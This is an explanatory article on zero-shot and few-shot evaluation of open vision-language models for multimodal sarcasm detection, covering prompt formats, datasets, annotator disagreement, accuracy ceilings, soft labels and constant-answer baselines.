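# Zero-shot and few-shot evaluation of open vision-language models on irony and other subjective judgements

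## Models, tasks and prompting regimes

Multimodal sarcasm detection is the task of deciding whether a post that combines an image with a caption is sarcastic. Researchers used to train a dedicated classifier for it on thousands of labelled posts. Increasingly, they instead ask a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text and produces text, without training it on the task. A vision-language model is open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that its training produced. Researchers use the same procedure for related questions, such as whether a meme is hateful.

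*Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Basnet, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with a bleak photo captioned "wow. what a great view!" The caption is sarcastic because it praises a view that the photo shows to be poor. Recognizing this requires both the photo and the caption, since the caption alone reads as plain enthusiasm and the photo alone is just a dreary picture.

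Researchers call a clash between a caption and its picture incongruity. Incongruity can signal sarcasm, but it can also occur without it. A caption copied by accident from another photo would clash with the picture, though nobody would mean anything by it. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) built the test set *PragMatch* around this distinction. In other posts, the caption itself contains the clash. *Nice perfume. How long did you marinate in it?* (Desai, Chakraborty and Akhtar, 2021) includes a caption whose writer professes love for a dial-up connection and adds the hashtag #wtf, so a reader can recognise the tone without seeing the picture.

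Irony here means saying something other than what one means, and sarcasm is irony with a target. Goel, Chauhan and Akhtar (2025), in *Target-Augmented Shared Fusion-based Multimodal Sarcasm Explanation Generation*, asked annotators to write down each post's target, defined as the "entity, phenomenon, concept, or fact being ridiculed". Desai and colleagues define sarcasm more harshly, as usually serving to hurt, insult or offend someone. A wry remark about a bad view is clearly sarcastic under the broader definition, but only arguably so under the harsher one. Most datasets use the label "sarcastic" for both senses.

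Whether a post is sarcastic is a subjective judgement. Competent people can disagree about it without either being wrong, which is not true of counting the cars in a photo. The "correct" answer in a test of sarcasm is therefore a record of what certain people thought.

### How an open vision-language model produces an answer

*Can Large Vision-Language Models Understand Multimodal Sarcasm?* (Wang, Zhang and Jing, 2025) describes the usual design as an image encoder, a text decoder and a connector that aligns the two. The image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. LLaVA-1.5, one of the most widely tested open models, uses the encoder from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with text. The connector converts the encoder's numbers into the same form as tokens, the word-pieces that a language model takes as input. In BLIP2, which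 is also commonly tested, the connector is a small network called the Q-former, which condenses the picture into a small, fixed number of tokens.

The language model receives the image tokens and the text of the prompt as one sequence. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A "Yes" to the question "Is this sarcastic?" is therefore a likely continuation of the sequence, not the output of a separate sarcasm detector. If the encoder or the connector loses a detail, such as the wording of a small sign, the language model cannot recover it. The caption alone may also make "Yes" the likelier token, whatever the picture shows.

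Open weights help an evaluator in three ways. The version is fixed, because a downloaded file does not change. With a hosted model the evaluator depends on the company: Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SEAF*, name the dated snapshot of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max that they queried, and others can repeat the test only while Alibaba keeps serving it. Open weights also give access to the token probabilities, which companies often withhold or restrict. Mukhametsharip and colleagues used these to compute a sarcasm score for each post:

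*s* = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

Here P(Yes) is the total probability of the tokens that count as "Yes", and P(No) is the same for "No". A positive score means a verdict of "sarcastic". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, the model answers "No" and the score is about −0.7. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.98, the answer is still "No", but the score is about −4.6. Telling the two cases apart requires access to the probabilities.

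An evaluation of an open model can be repeated if the evaluator fixes and publishes the settings. Mukhametsharip and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which removes chance from the choice of tokens. Basnet and colleagues list a temperature of 0.7, which introduces chance if the software samples tokens. They also loaded most of their models at reduced numerical precision. Reproducing their figures requires these details as well as the weights.

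New open models arrive every few weeks. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts text, images and video, in early December 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Its developer, Qwen, distributes it on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use. Ant Group released Ling-3.2-air, which takes the same kinds of input, in November under the similarly permissive MIT licence (TechNode, *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license*, 2026). Moonshot AI added vision to a formerly text-only line with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 (Raschka, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Z.ai's GLM-4.6V comes in two sizes, with 106 billion and 9 billion parameters according to VentureBeat.

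Sarcasm evaluations lag behind these releases. Basnet and colleagues tested BLIP2, InstructBLIP, OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, PaliGemma, Gemma3 and Qwen-VL, several of which date from 2023. *PragMatch* was published in August 2026, but its four main models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, date from 2024 and early 2025. A low score in either study may not hold for Qwen4.

### One question, four prompts

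A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the item to judge. The version below simplifies the wording that researchers use, and the descriptions in parentheses stand for images.

```
Decide whether the caption is sarcastic, given the image.
Answer Yes or No.

Image: (the bleak photo)
Caption: wow. what a great view!
Answer:
```

A one-shot prompt places one solved example, called a demonstration, before the item. The prompt here uses a sarcastic post from *MMSD2.0* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

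```
Decide whether the caption is sarcastic, given the image.
Answer Yes or No.

Image: (a traffic jam)
Caption: I love the traffic in this city so much
Answer: Yes

Image: (the bleak photo)
Caption: wow. what a great view!
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations, usually covering both answers. The parking post comes from Desai and colleagues, and the birthday post is made up.

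```
Decide whether the caption is sarcastic, given the image.
Answer Yes or No.

Image: (a traffic jam)
Caption: I love the traffic in this city so much
Answer: Yes

Image: (a car partly blocking a disabled parking space)
Caption: This guy gets a gold star for excellent parking
Answer: Yes

Image: (a child blowing out candles)
Caption: Six years old today
Answer: No

Image: (the bleak photo)
Caption: wow. what a great view!
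Answer:
```

A chain-of-thought prompt asks for written reasoning before the verdict. The steps here follow those of Mukhametsharip and colleagues.

In a step-by-step prompt for sarcasm detection, the model must decide whether a caption is sarcastic, given the image. It first describes what the image shows and conveys, then does the same for the caption. It then states what the two convey together, works out what the author wanted to say, and answers Yes or No.

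Image: (the bleak photo)
Caption: wow. what a great view!
```

These prompts leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them so that the model's answers better fit a set of labelled examples. Qin and colleagues trained their own classifier this way, with ten passes over 19,816 posts. A demonstration affects the answer only while it is in the prompt. Researchers call this temporary effect in-context learning. A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, and a chain-of-thought prompt adds none, but it changes the text the model produces before its verdict, and that text becomes part of the input for the verdict.

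Prompting regimes with the same name can differ between studies. Mukhametsharip and colleagues contrast "zero-shot" with "chain-of-thought", but neither of their prompts contains a solved example, so both are zero-shot as the term is used here. Basnet and colleagues report few-shot results for BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, but these two models received only the image to be judged. Their demonstrations were text without pictures, which is poorly suited to demonstrating a relation between picture and text. Developers can set the reasoning effort of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a newer model, to one of four levels or switch it off. The same zero-shot prompt may therefore produce an immediate answer or a long deliberation, so papers need to report the setting with the score.

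Both studies exclude replies other than "Yes" or "No" from their results. Their accuracy figures therefore cover only the posts for which a model gave a usable answer, which may not be the whole test set.

### The datasets

Three collections of social media posts supply most of the material for these tests. The counts are those that Basnet and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Sarcastic | Not sarcastic | Language | Task |
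|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSD2.0 | 11,651 | 12,980 | English | Yes-or-no detection |
| SarcNet | 1,875 | 1,460 | English and Chinese | Yes-or-no detection |
| MuSE, or MORE | 3,510 | 0 | English | Explaining the sarcasm |

MMSD2.0 is a corrected version of MMSD, a dataset of Twitter posts from 2019. Basnet and colleagues drew 3,000 posts at random from MMSD2.0 and 3,000 from SarcNet for their detection tests. MMSD3.0, a successor that appeared in 2026, has 10,833 posts with two to four images each.

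The explanation set has two names. Desai and colleagues called the task "MuSE" and the dataset "MORE", while Basnet and colleagues call the dataset MuSE. Each post comes with one English sentence that explains the irony. For the parking post, the explanation is that the car partly covers a space reserved for disabled drivers. The set cannot test detection because every post is sarcastic, so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 100%.

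The explanation set also very probably shares posts with MMSD2.0. Desai and colleagues gathered its posts from three older collections, one of which contributed 10,560 sarcastic posts, exactly the number in the original MMSD. Basnet and colleagues took their sarcastic demonstrations from the explanation set and tested on MMSD2.0, so unless they removed duplicates, a demonstration could in principle reappear as a test item.

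### From trained classifiers to prompted models

Most early work on sarcasm used text alone and treated detection as a supervised classification problem, according to *A Survey of Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Farabi, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2024). Qin and colleagues date the first attempt to combine text and image features to 2016. Later systems linked the two with attention mechanisms and then with graphs, and in 2023 Qin and colleagues trained a classifier on top of CLIP that reached 85.64% accuracy on MMSD2.0. Broad benchmarks in 2023 and 2024 tested general models but included only a little sarcasm, and newer models have since replaced nearly all the ones tested. In 2025, Wang and colleagues and Basnet and colleagues evaluated prompted models specifically on sarcasm and reported accuracies from 43% to 73%, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

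The most recent comparison is from Wan and colleagues in November 2026. On MMSD2.0, the closed model GPT-5.4 scored 72.85% zero-shot, while the classifier they trained scored 85.68%. On MMSD3.0, the open model GLM-4.6V scored 75.19% zero-shot, slightly more than GPT-5.4 (73.86%) and well above LLaVA-1.5 (61.12%), while the trained classifier scored 86.76%. Prompted models have improved, but training on the task still adds more than ten points. Part of that advantage may come from learning how a particular dataset assigns its labels, which a zero-shot model cannot do.

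### The confusion table

Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 zero-shot on the 2,409 test posts of the original MMSD and reported an accuracy of 41.1% and an F1 of 57.4%. These percentages are calculated from four counts. The table below gives those counts to within a few posts, worked out from the accuracy, the F1 and the number of posts under each label.

| | Model answers "sarcastic" | Model answers "not sarcastic" |
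|---|---|---|
| Label: sarcastic (959) | 956 true positives | 3 false negatives |
| Label: not sarcastic (1,450) | 1,416 false positives | 34 true negatives |

- Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model got right: (956 + 34) / 2,409 = 41.1%.
- Precision is the share of its "sarcastic" answers that were right: 956 / (956 + 1,416) = 40.3%.
- Recall is the share of the sarcastic posts that it caught: 956 / 959 = 99.7%.
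- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 57.4%.

LLaVA-1.5 labelled nearly every post sarcastic, a case of response bias. Its F1 of 57.4% obscures this because F1 does not count true negatives and the near-perfect recall raises the score.

Some researchers instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "sarcastic" and the F1 for "not sarcastic". For the table above, the F1 for "not sarcastic" is under 5% and the macro-F1 is about 31%. In a two-class test, macro-F1 can never exceed accuracy, so an F1 above the accuracy, as in this table, must be for a single class. This check is useful because published tables mix the two measures. Wan and colleagues, for example, give macro-F1 for their own system but keep whatever definition each earlier paper used. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal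 LLMs*, consider accuracy and F1 suitable for testing whether a model separates the classes, but weak evidence of understanding, since recurring surface patterns can also lead to the right label.

The row totals depend on the annotators. When Qin and colleagues hired people to recheck the posts that MMSD had labelled "not sarcastic", the number of sarcastic posts among the same 2,409 rose from 959 to 1,037. A model that answered "Yes" to every post would have 39.8% accuracy on the original labels and 43.0% on the revised ones.

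## What the human labels record

The original and revised labels differ because MMSD relied mainly on the people who wrote the posts, while MMSD2.0 relied partly on hired readers. The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on who these people were and what they could see.

### From hashtags to hired readers

In *Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection in Twitter with Hierarchical Fusion Model* (2019), Cai, Cai and Wan built MMSD from English tweets with pictures. They labelled a tweet sarcastic if it had a hashtag such as #sarcasm and not sarcastic otherwise. This is called distant supervision, and it produces thousands of labels without anyone reading the posts. They discarded tweets that contained links or used words such as "sarcasm" or "ironic" in the running text, then checked the development and test labels by hand.

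The hashtag rule can mislabel posts in both directions. Someone who writes "#sarcasm annoys me!" is talking about sarcasm, not using it, and many people are sarcastic without adding the hashtag. The rule also left cues to the label in the captions. Qin and colleagues found that sarcastic posts in MMSD averaged more than one hashtag, while the others averaged fewer than one. Of the emoji words, 80.7% appeared under only one of the two labels. RoBERTa, a text-only classifier, reached 93.97% accuracy on MMSD, higher than every system in the comparison that used both text and images.

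For MMSD2.0, Qin and colleagues deleted all hashtags and emoji words from the captions. They also hired people to recheck the "not sarcastic" posts. These people could answer "sarcasm", "not sarcasm" or "undecided", and three experts settled the undecided cases. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 79.66%, though some of that drop may come from the new labels rather than the deletions.

The rereading changed the label of 1,091 of 14,075 posts, about 8%, to sarcastic. Qin and colleagues did not reread the posts already labelled sarcastic in MMSD, so the two labels in MMSD2.0 have different origins. About 91% of the sarcastic posts have that label because the person who posted them added a hashtag, which the dataset no longer shows. The remaining posts were labelled by a hired reader.

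Deleting hashtags can also remove the evidence for the label. Cai and colleagues cite a tweet that calls a very hot day "totally normal" and adds the hashtags #itstoohotalready and #climatechangeisreal, which show the author's real opinion. Without the hashtags, the label stays the same, but a reader has to work out that opinion from the picture.

SarcNet's annotators gave separate labels to the caption, the image and the pair. The caption "wow. what a great view!" can be labelled "not sarcastic" on its own and "sarcastic" when paired with its bleak photo. An evaluator has to use the label for the pair, since the model receives both the caption and the image.

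### What authors mean and what readers see

A hashtag label comes from the author and is evidence of what the author meant. A majority vote among annotators estimates what a typical reader perceives. The individual votes are needed to see how readers divide, for example that they split 70 to 30.

Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, measured how far tweet authors and readers differ on what is sarcastic. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, and had them explain the sarcastic one and rephrase it plainly. After quality checks they had 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets, none of which depended on a picture. Three other people labelled each tweet, and the majority label was used.

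The readers missed 30% of the tweets whose authors meant them sarcastically. Of the tweets that readers found sarcastic, 45% were sincere according to their authors. Sincere tweets outnumbered sarcastic ones by almost five to one, so these errors affected only about 12% of the sincere tweets.

One tweet in the set thanks a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The person who posted it explained that the writer had berated them in front of the audience. Nothing in the tweet reveals this, so a reader who takes it as sincere has not misread it.

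Authors also use the word "sarcastic" loosely. A linguist who sorted the 777 tweets classed only 324 as sarcasm in the narrow sense, which required criticism of an addressee. The linguist classed another 245 as irony and the rest as satire, exaggeration, understatement or rhetorical questions.

Sarcasm hashtags and hired annotators' labels also differ in older data. Oprea and Magdy retrieved 1,832 tweets from a collection that annotators had labelled without seeing the sarcasm hashtags. The annotators had called 58% of the originally tagged tweets non-sarcastic. In another paper, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), they found that an author's past tweets helped to predict the author's own tags but not the annotators' labels. They concluded that the two labelling methods capture different phenomena.

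Labels also vary with the readers' background. Oprea and Magdy describe an earlier study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled. Indians and Americans disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did.

A high score on MMSD2.0 is thus mainly evidence that a model can predict which posts their writers tagged as sarcastic, with the tags removed, and can avoid flagging posts in which a hired reader saw no sarcasm. It is weaker evidence that the model detects sarcasm where ordinary readers do.

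### Two readers and 400 captions

*PragMatch* pairs photos from MMSD2.0 with their original sarcastic captions, with literal descriptions, and with descriptions of other, similar-looking photos. Mukhametsharip and colleagues asked two annotators to judge whether the caption was sarcastic with respect to the image in 400 such pairs. The annotators agreed on 77.5% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.518.

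Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement. P_e is the rate expected if each annotator had called the same number of items sarcastic but picked them at random. For example, if both call 37% of the captions sarcastic, they will agree by chance on 0.37² + 0.63², or about 53%. The *PragMatch* figures imply the same chance rate: (0.775 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533) = 0.518. The annotators therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is "moderate" on a common scale. In iSarcasm, the kappas between pairs of readers were lower, from 0.36 to 0.39.

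Qin and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.811, from a second reading of 1,000 annotated posts. The posts apparently came from those MMSD had labelled "not sarcastic", most of which are unremarkable. If about 8% of the sample was sarcastic, as in the full set of reread posts, a kappa of 0.811 means agreement on about 97% of the posts. Qin and colleagues had also admitted only annotators who scored at least 85% on an expert-marked test. The figure is reassuring about the reread posts, but it does not measure whether readers would agree with the hashtags that posters chose.

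The *PragMatch* check does bear on that question, because its sarcastic captions come from MMSD2.0's training set, where about 90% of the sarcastic labels derive from hashtags. The two annotators called only 71.5% of these captions sarcastic. They agreed with the benchmark on 93.5% of the literal captions and all of the mismatched ones, so nearly all their disagreements were over captions that the benchmark labelled sarcastic and they did not. The 28.5% they rejected is close to the 30% that readers missed in iSarcasm, though iSarcasm has no pictures and the match may be a coincidence.

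The annotators may have rejected a caption because the deleted hashtag contained the point of the joke, because the sarcasm depended on something only the author's followers knew, or because the author used the tag carelessly. They may also have missed some of the sarcasm. The check cannot separate these causes, but it does show that the human row in the results is not an upper limit for models. A model that accepts more than 71.5% of the sarcastic captions agrees more closely with the authors' tags than the two annotators did. This could be because it better recognizes what authors mean, or because it tends to answer "Yes".

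Two annotators are also too few to represent readers in general. With 400 items, sampling error on the agreement rate is only about four points either way, but a different pair of people could have produced a quite different rate. In *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), three native speakers of Yorùbá labelled the same 436 texts. The kappa was 0.87 for one pair and 0.67 for another. One annotator called 31% of the texts sarcastic, another 41% and the third 46%. When the team interviewed them afterwards, it found that all three had recognised the same signs of sarcasm but differed in how much evidence they wanted before using the label.

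Student research assistants from the research group annotated *PragMatch*. Mukhametsharip and colleagues do not report how many of the 400 captions were labelled sarcastic, or how they combined the two sets of answers into one human score. The 71.5% human score is best read as a sign that the labels may be unreliable, not as a measurement of human ability.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

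Disagreement among readers limits the accuracy that any model can reach. Suppose a share *p* of readers calls a post sarcastic, and the test uses the label of one reader chosen at random. A model that answers "sarcastic" matches that label with probability *p*, and one that answers "not sarcastic" matches it with probability 1 − *p*. Mixing the two answers gives a probability in between. A model therefore does best by giving the answer that most readers would give, which matches the label with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). The best expected accuracy on a test set is the average of this value over its posts.

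Here is the calculation for five invented posts:

| Post | Readers who call it sarcastic | Best answer | Chance of matching one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | Sarcastic | 100% |
| B | 80% | Sarcastic | 80% |
| C | 60% | Sarcastic | 60% |
| D | 50% | Either | 50% |
| E | 10% | Not sarcastic | 90% |
| Average | | | 76% |

Even a model that predicted exactly how readers divide on every post would average only 76% accuracy. A model with 73% accuracy would therefore be close to the limit, although it would appear to be wrong about a quarter of the time.

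Labels on real sarcasm data can be just as divided. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity, max(*p*, 1 − *p*), to measure agreement. It averages 0.76 across 5,912 texts, each labelled for sarcasm by four to six people.

Estimates of this kind tend to be too high when there are few annotators. If readers in general are evenly split on a post, the true value is 50%. But three annotators cannot split evenly. They will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the estimate will average 75%.

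If a paper reports only how often two annotators agreed, that rate still gives bounds on the ceiling. When a fraction *p* of readers would give a post one of two labels, two random readers agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never more than the post's ceiling, max(*p*, 1 − *p*). The average agreement rate *A* is therefore a lower bound. The upper bound is (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2, reached when readers split in the same proportion on every post. The 77.5% agreement in *PragMatch* puts the ceiling between 77.5% and about 87%. This generously assumes that the two annotators were typical readers.

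The formula applies only when the target is one reader's label. A majority label is easier to predict. If 60% of readers find a post sarcastic, a majority of a three-reader panel will agree 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel nearly always will. When the target is the author's own tag, the limit is how much of the author's intention the post reveals. A classifier trained on MMSD2.0 can also learn the habits of people who use sarcasm hashtags. Its score of 85% or 86% is therefore not limited by a ceiling calculated from readers' labels.

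### Scoring a model against a divided audience

Instead of treating disagreement as a limit on accuracy, an evaluator can test whether a model predicts it. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, did this with TikTok posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. Their material was 300 videos that TikTok had removed from the platform. Annotators had answered five yes-or-no questions about each one:

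- Is it political?
- Is it about Saxony or its election?
- Is it intolerant, meaning that it expresses or implies discriminatory, hateful or exclusionary attitudes?
- Is it "hedonic" entertainment, meant mainly to amuse or to stir emotions?
- Is it "eudaimonic" entertainment, meant to encourage reflection or civic engagement?

Ruiz and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals one minus the ratio of observed to chance-expected disagreement. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it also works with more than two annotators and with missing answers. The team split the questions at 0.667, a conventional threshold for reliability. The political question (0.81) and the Saxony question (0.74) were above it, while hedonic entertainment (0.55), intolerance (0.48) and eudaimonic entertainment (0.38) were below.

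Ruiz and colleagues tested three sizes of each of two open model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Each model received frames from the video, the post's metadata and the annotators' guidelines, and answered all five questions at once. They ran every model five times at a temperature of 0.7. For the questions with high agreement, they calculated F1 by comparing the majority answer from the five runs with the annotators' majority answer.

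For the other three questions they turned the five runs into a probability. A model that answers "intolerant" in four runs out of five gets a probability of 0.8. They compared this with the soft label, the share of annotators who chose "intolerant", using two measures. One, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the two numbers, averaged over all posts, and lower is better. Suppose three of five annotators call a video intolerant, so the soft label is 0.6. A model that answers "intolerant" in every run scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, one that does so in three runs scores 0, and one that never does scores 0.36. Against a majority label, the first two models would count as equally correct.

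Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole distribution of answers. If *P* is the model's distribution, *Q* the annotators' and *M* the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 for completely opposed ones. The model that always answers "intolerant" in the example gets 0.16. For yes-or-no questions the measure adds little to the Brier score, and in this study the two mostly rank the models alike.

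| Model | Political, F1 | Saxony, F1 | Intolerance, Brier | Hedonic, Brier | Eudaimonic, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

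In both families, the medium-sized model did better on intolerance than the largest one. Gemma 3 12B had a Brier score of 0.17 and a divergence of 0.13, compared with 0.31 and 0.22 for the 27B version. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, may be partly responsible. This training tends to make models more confident, so all five runs give the same answer even where people disagree. They conclude that benchmarks built on consensus labels can overstate what models can do.

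The evidence for a general rule about size is weak. Qwen2.5-VL 72B did better than the 7B version on both kinds of entertainment, and the Gemma models hardly differ on the eudaimonic question. The advantage of the medium size appears on one question for Qwen and two for Gemma, all from one dataset about one election. Ruiz and colleagues report no error bars. With 300 posts, a gap of 0.14 is probably too large to be due to the choice of posts, but a gap of 0.01 could easily be.

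A comparison with constant answers would also have helped. A program that gave every post a probability of 0.5 could never have a Brier score above 0.25, since it is never more than 0.5 away from the soft label. Gemma 3 27B scored worse than 0.25 on intolerance and on hedonic entertainment, and all six models are close to 0.25 on the eudaimonic question. A low score can also be misleading. If annotators found few of the videos intolerant, a model that always answered "no" would score well without predicting where people disagree. Qwen2.5-VL 7B has the best score on intolerance, but it also missed 28% of the political videos and 44% of those about Saxony, so it may just tend to answer "no".

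Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a model's probability. If a model's true probability matches a soft label of 0.6, random variation across the five runs will still give it an average Brier score of 0.048. A model that always gives the same answer has no such penalty. Reading the token probabilities directly would avoid the problem.

Ruiz and colleagues divided the questions, not the individual posts. Annotators surely agreed about some intolerance cases and disagreed about some political ones. Sorting the posts within each question by agreement would vary only the disagreement.

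### Asking a model to predict the disagreement

Another approach is to tell the model that people disagree and ask for their range of answers. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the Gap* with four open text-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their three datasets covered hate speech about Brexit, offensive tweets and abuse of chatbots, and kept the individual annotators' votes. The models had to produce a single verdict, a list of individual votes such as [0,0,1,1,0], or a pair of proportions such as [0.7, 0.3]. Some prompts also told the model that the task was subjective and asked it to consider different perspectives, such as those of Muslim immigrants.

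The models did poorly when asked for votes or proportions. They tended to repeat a few patterns, such as giving 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the tweet, or having every imagined annotator vote the same way. Muscato and colleagues usually got closer to the real distribution by asking for a single verdict and using the probability the model gave it. They measured closeness with cross-entropy, which rises as a model puts less probability on the answers that annotators chose. The best zero-shot result on the Brexit tweets was 0.35 with a single verdict and 0.52 with proportions, and on the chatbot data it was 0.23 and 0.42. Proportions did slightly better on the offensive tweets, at 0.32 against 0.35 for the verdict.

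Asking for several perspectives helped with single verdicts in most zero-shot tests. It cut DeepSeek-7b-chat's Jensen-Shannon divergence on the Brexit tweets from 0.36 to 0.19. Accuracy against the majority label was 89.28% with both prompts, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

Further training is another option. Lu and colleagues trained models to give a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1, and rewarded confidence that matched the share of annotators who agreed. They report that the models' confidence then followed human disagreement more closely, with no loss in task performance. Because these models learned from annotators' votes, the result doesn't show how a model would do in a zero-shot test.

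In *MultiPICo*, Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024) built a multilingual irony corpus and examined prompts that assign a model a particular perspective. None of these prompting experiments used captioned photos, and the models that Muscato and colleagues tested are now old. It is still unknown whether current open vision-language models can predict how readers divide over a sarcastic post.

### Majority labels and soft labels

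A majority label is worth keeping for several reasons. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and a test of that decision needs one answer per post. Majority voting also removes some careless mistakes that a soft label would preserve. With three annotators, one person's mistake produces the same soft label as a view held by a third of the public. Most published results use one label per item, so a new study needs one too for its figures to be comparable.

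The argument for soft labels is that a majority vote treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous vote. A model that gives the minority answer gets no credit, although many competent readers would give the same answer. A model that is certain about every post is not penalized for overconfidence. If the minority comes mostly from one group, such as the people a meme is aimed at, majority labels remove that group's view throughout the dataset.

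The choice between soft and majority labels can change which system looks best. EXIST 2026, a competition on detecting sexism in memes, ranked systems separately on each. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on the annotators' votes. Its best entries in the three tasks came fourth, fourth and first on soft labels, but fourteenth, twelfth and eighth on majority labels. Some of this gap may be easy to close, because the team converted probabilities into labels at a threshold of 0.5 without tuning it.

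An evaluator does not have to choose between a majority label and a soft label if the dataset includes the individual votes. Jimoh and colleagues publish both labels for each Yorùbá text, and their annotators split two to one on 17% of the texts. MMSD2.0 has only one label per post, so anyone who wants to know how readers split on its posts has to collect new votes.

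## Accuracy when a model favours one answer

Disagreement among readers limits how high an accuracy score can go. A model can also get some answers right without judging the posts. Its accuracy will equal the share of posts that are sarcastic if it always answers "yes", or the share that are not if it always answers "no". An accuracy figure means little without a comparison to both of these scores.

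### Seven models and two constant answers

In October 2025, Basnet and colleagues published an evaluation of seven open models, from BLIP2 with 2.7 billion parameters to Gemma3 with 27 billion, on 3,000 posts from each of MMSD2.0 and SarcNet. They told each model to reply "No" if the caption was not sarcastic, and otherwise to reply "Yes" and add a plain rewording of the caption on the next line. A script then read the verdict from the start of the reply. They report only accuracy for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, so a reader cannot see how often a model answered "Yes".

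A model that labelled every post sarcastic would be 56% accurate on SarcNet (1,875 of 3,335 posts) and 47% accurate on MMSD2.0 (11,651 of 24,631). The table compares these baselines with the zero-shot results.

| | SarcNet | MMSD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 56% | 47% |
| Always "no" | 44% | 53% |
| InstructBLIP | 67% | 64% |
| Gemma3 | 66% | 60% |
| PaliGemma | 57% | 56% |
| LLaVA | 57% | 46% |
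| OpenFlamingo | 43% | 52% |
| BLIP2 | 43% | 53% |
| Qwen-VL | 43% | 51% |

On both datasets, BLIP2, OpenFlamingo and Qwen-VL score within two points of the accuracy of always answering "no", and LLaVA scores within two points of the accuracy of always answering "yes". BLIP2's accuracy also stayed at 43% to 44% on SarcNet and 52% to 53% on MMSD2.0 when the prompt contained demonstrations.

A match on one dataset could be a coincidence, but a match on two is harder to explain away. If *b* is the base rate of sarcasm, and a model is right on a share *r*₁ of the sarcastic posts and a share *r*₀ of the others, then

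accuracy = *b* × *r*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *r*₀

The base rate is about 9 points lower in MMSD2.0 than in SarcNet. If a model has the same *r*₁ and *r*₀ on both, its accuracy changes by 9 points times the difference between *r*₁ and *r*₀. LLaVA's accuracy fell by 11 points and BLIP2's rose by 10. Even allowing for rounding and sampling error, changes that large require a difference close to 1, so each model must be right on nearly all the posts with one label and almost none with the other. This assumes that each model behaves the same way on both datasets, which may be untrue because SarcNet includes Chinese posts.

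The scores are consistent with models always giving the same answer, but do not prove it. If all seven models judged the same 3,000 posts from MMSD2.0, every model that always answered "no" would get the same score, yet BLIP2 scored 53%, OpenFlamingo 52% and Qwen-VL 51%. A few "yes" answers could explain the differences, as could the replies that Basnet and colleagues excluded because the script could not read them. They do not report how many replies they excluded for each model.

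Counting each model's "Yes" answers would show whether it favours one answer. Basnet and colleagues list prompt templates, random seeds and data splits among the materials they released, but not the models' answers to individual posts. Since the weights are open, anyone with the hardware can run the models again and count the answers.

Basnet and colleagues call LLaVA one of the weakest classifiers and write that it fails to detect sarcasm. But if LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, it caught almost all the sarcasm and failed to recognise sincerity. BLIP2, which had a similar average score, would have the opposite fault of missing sarcasm.

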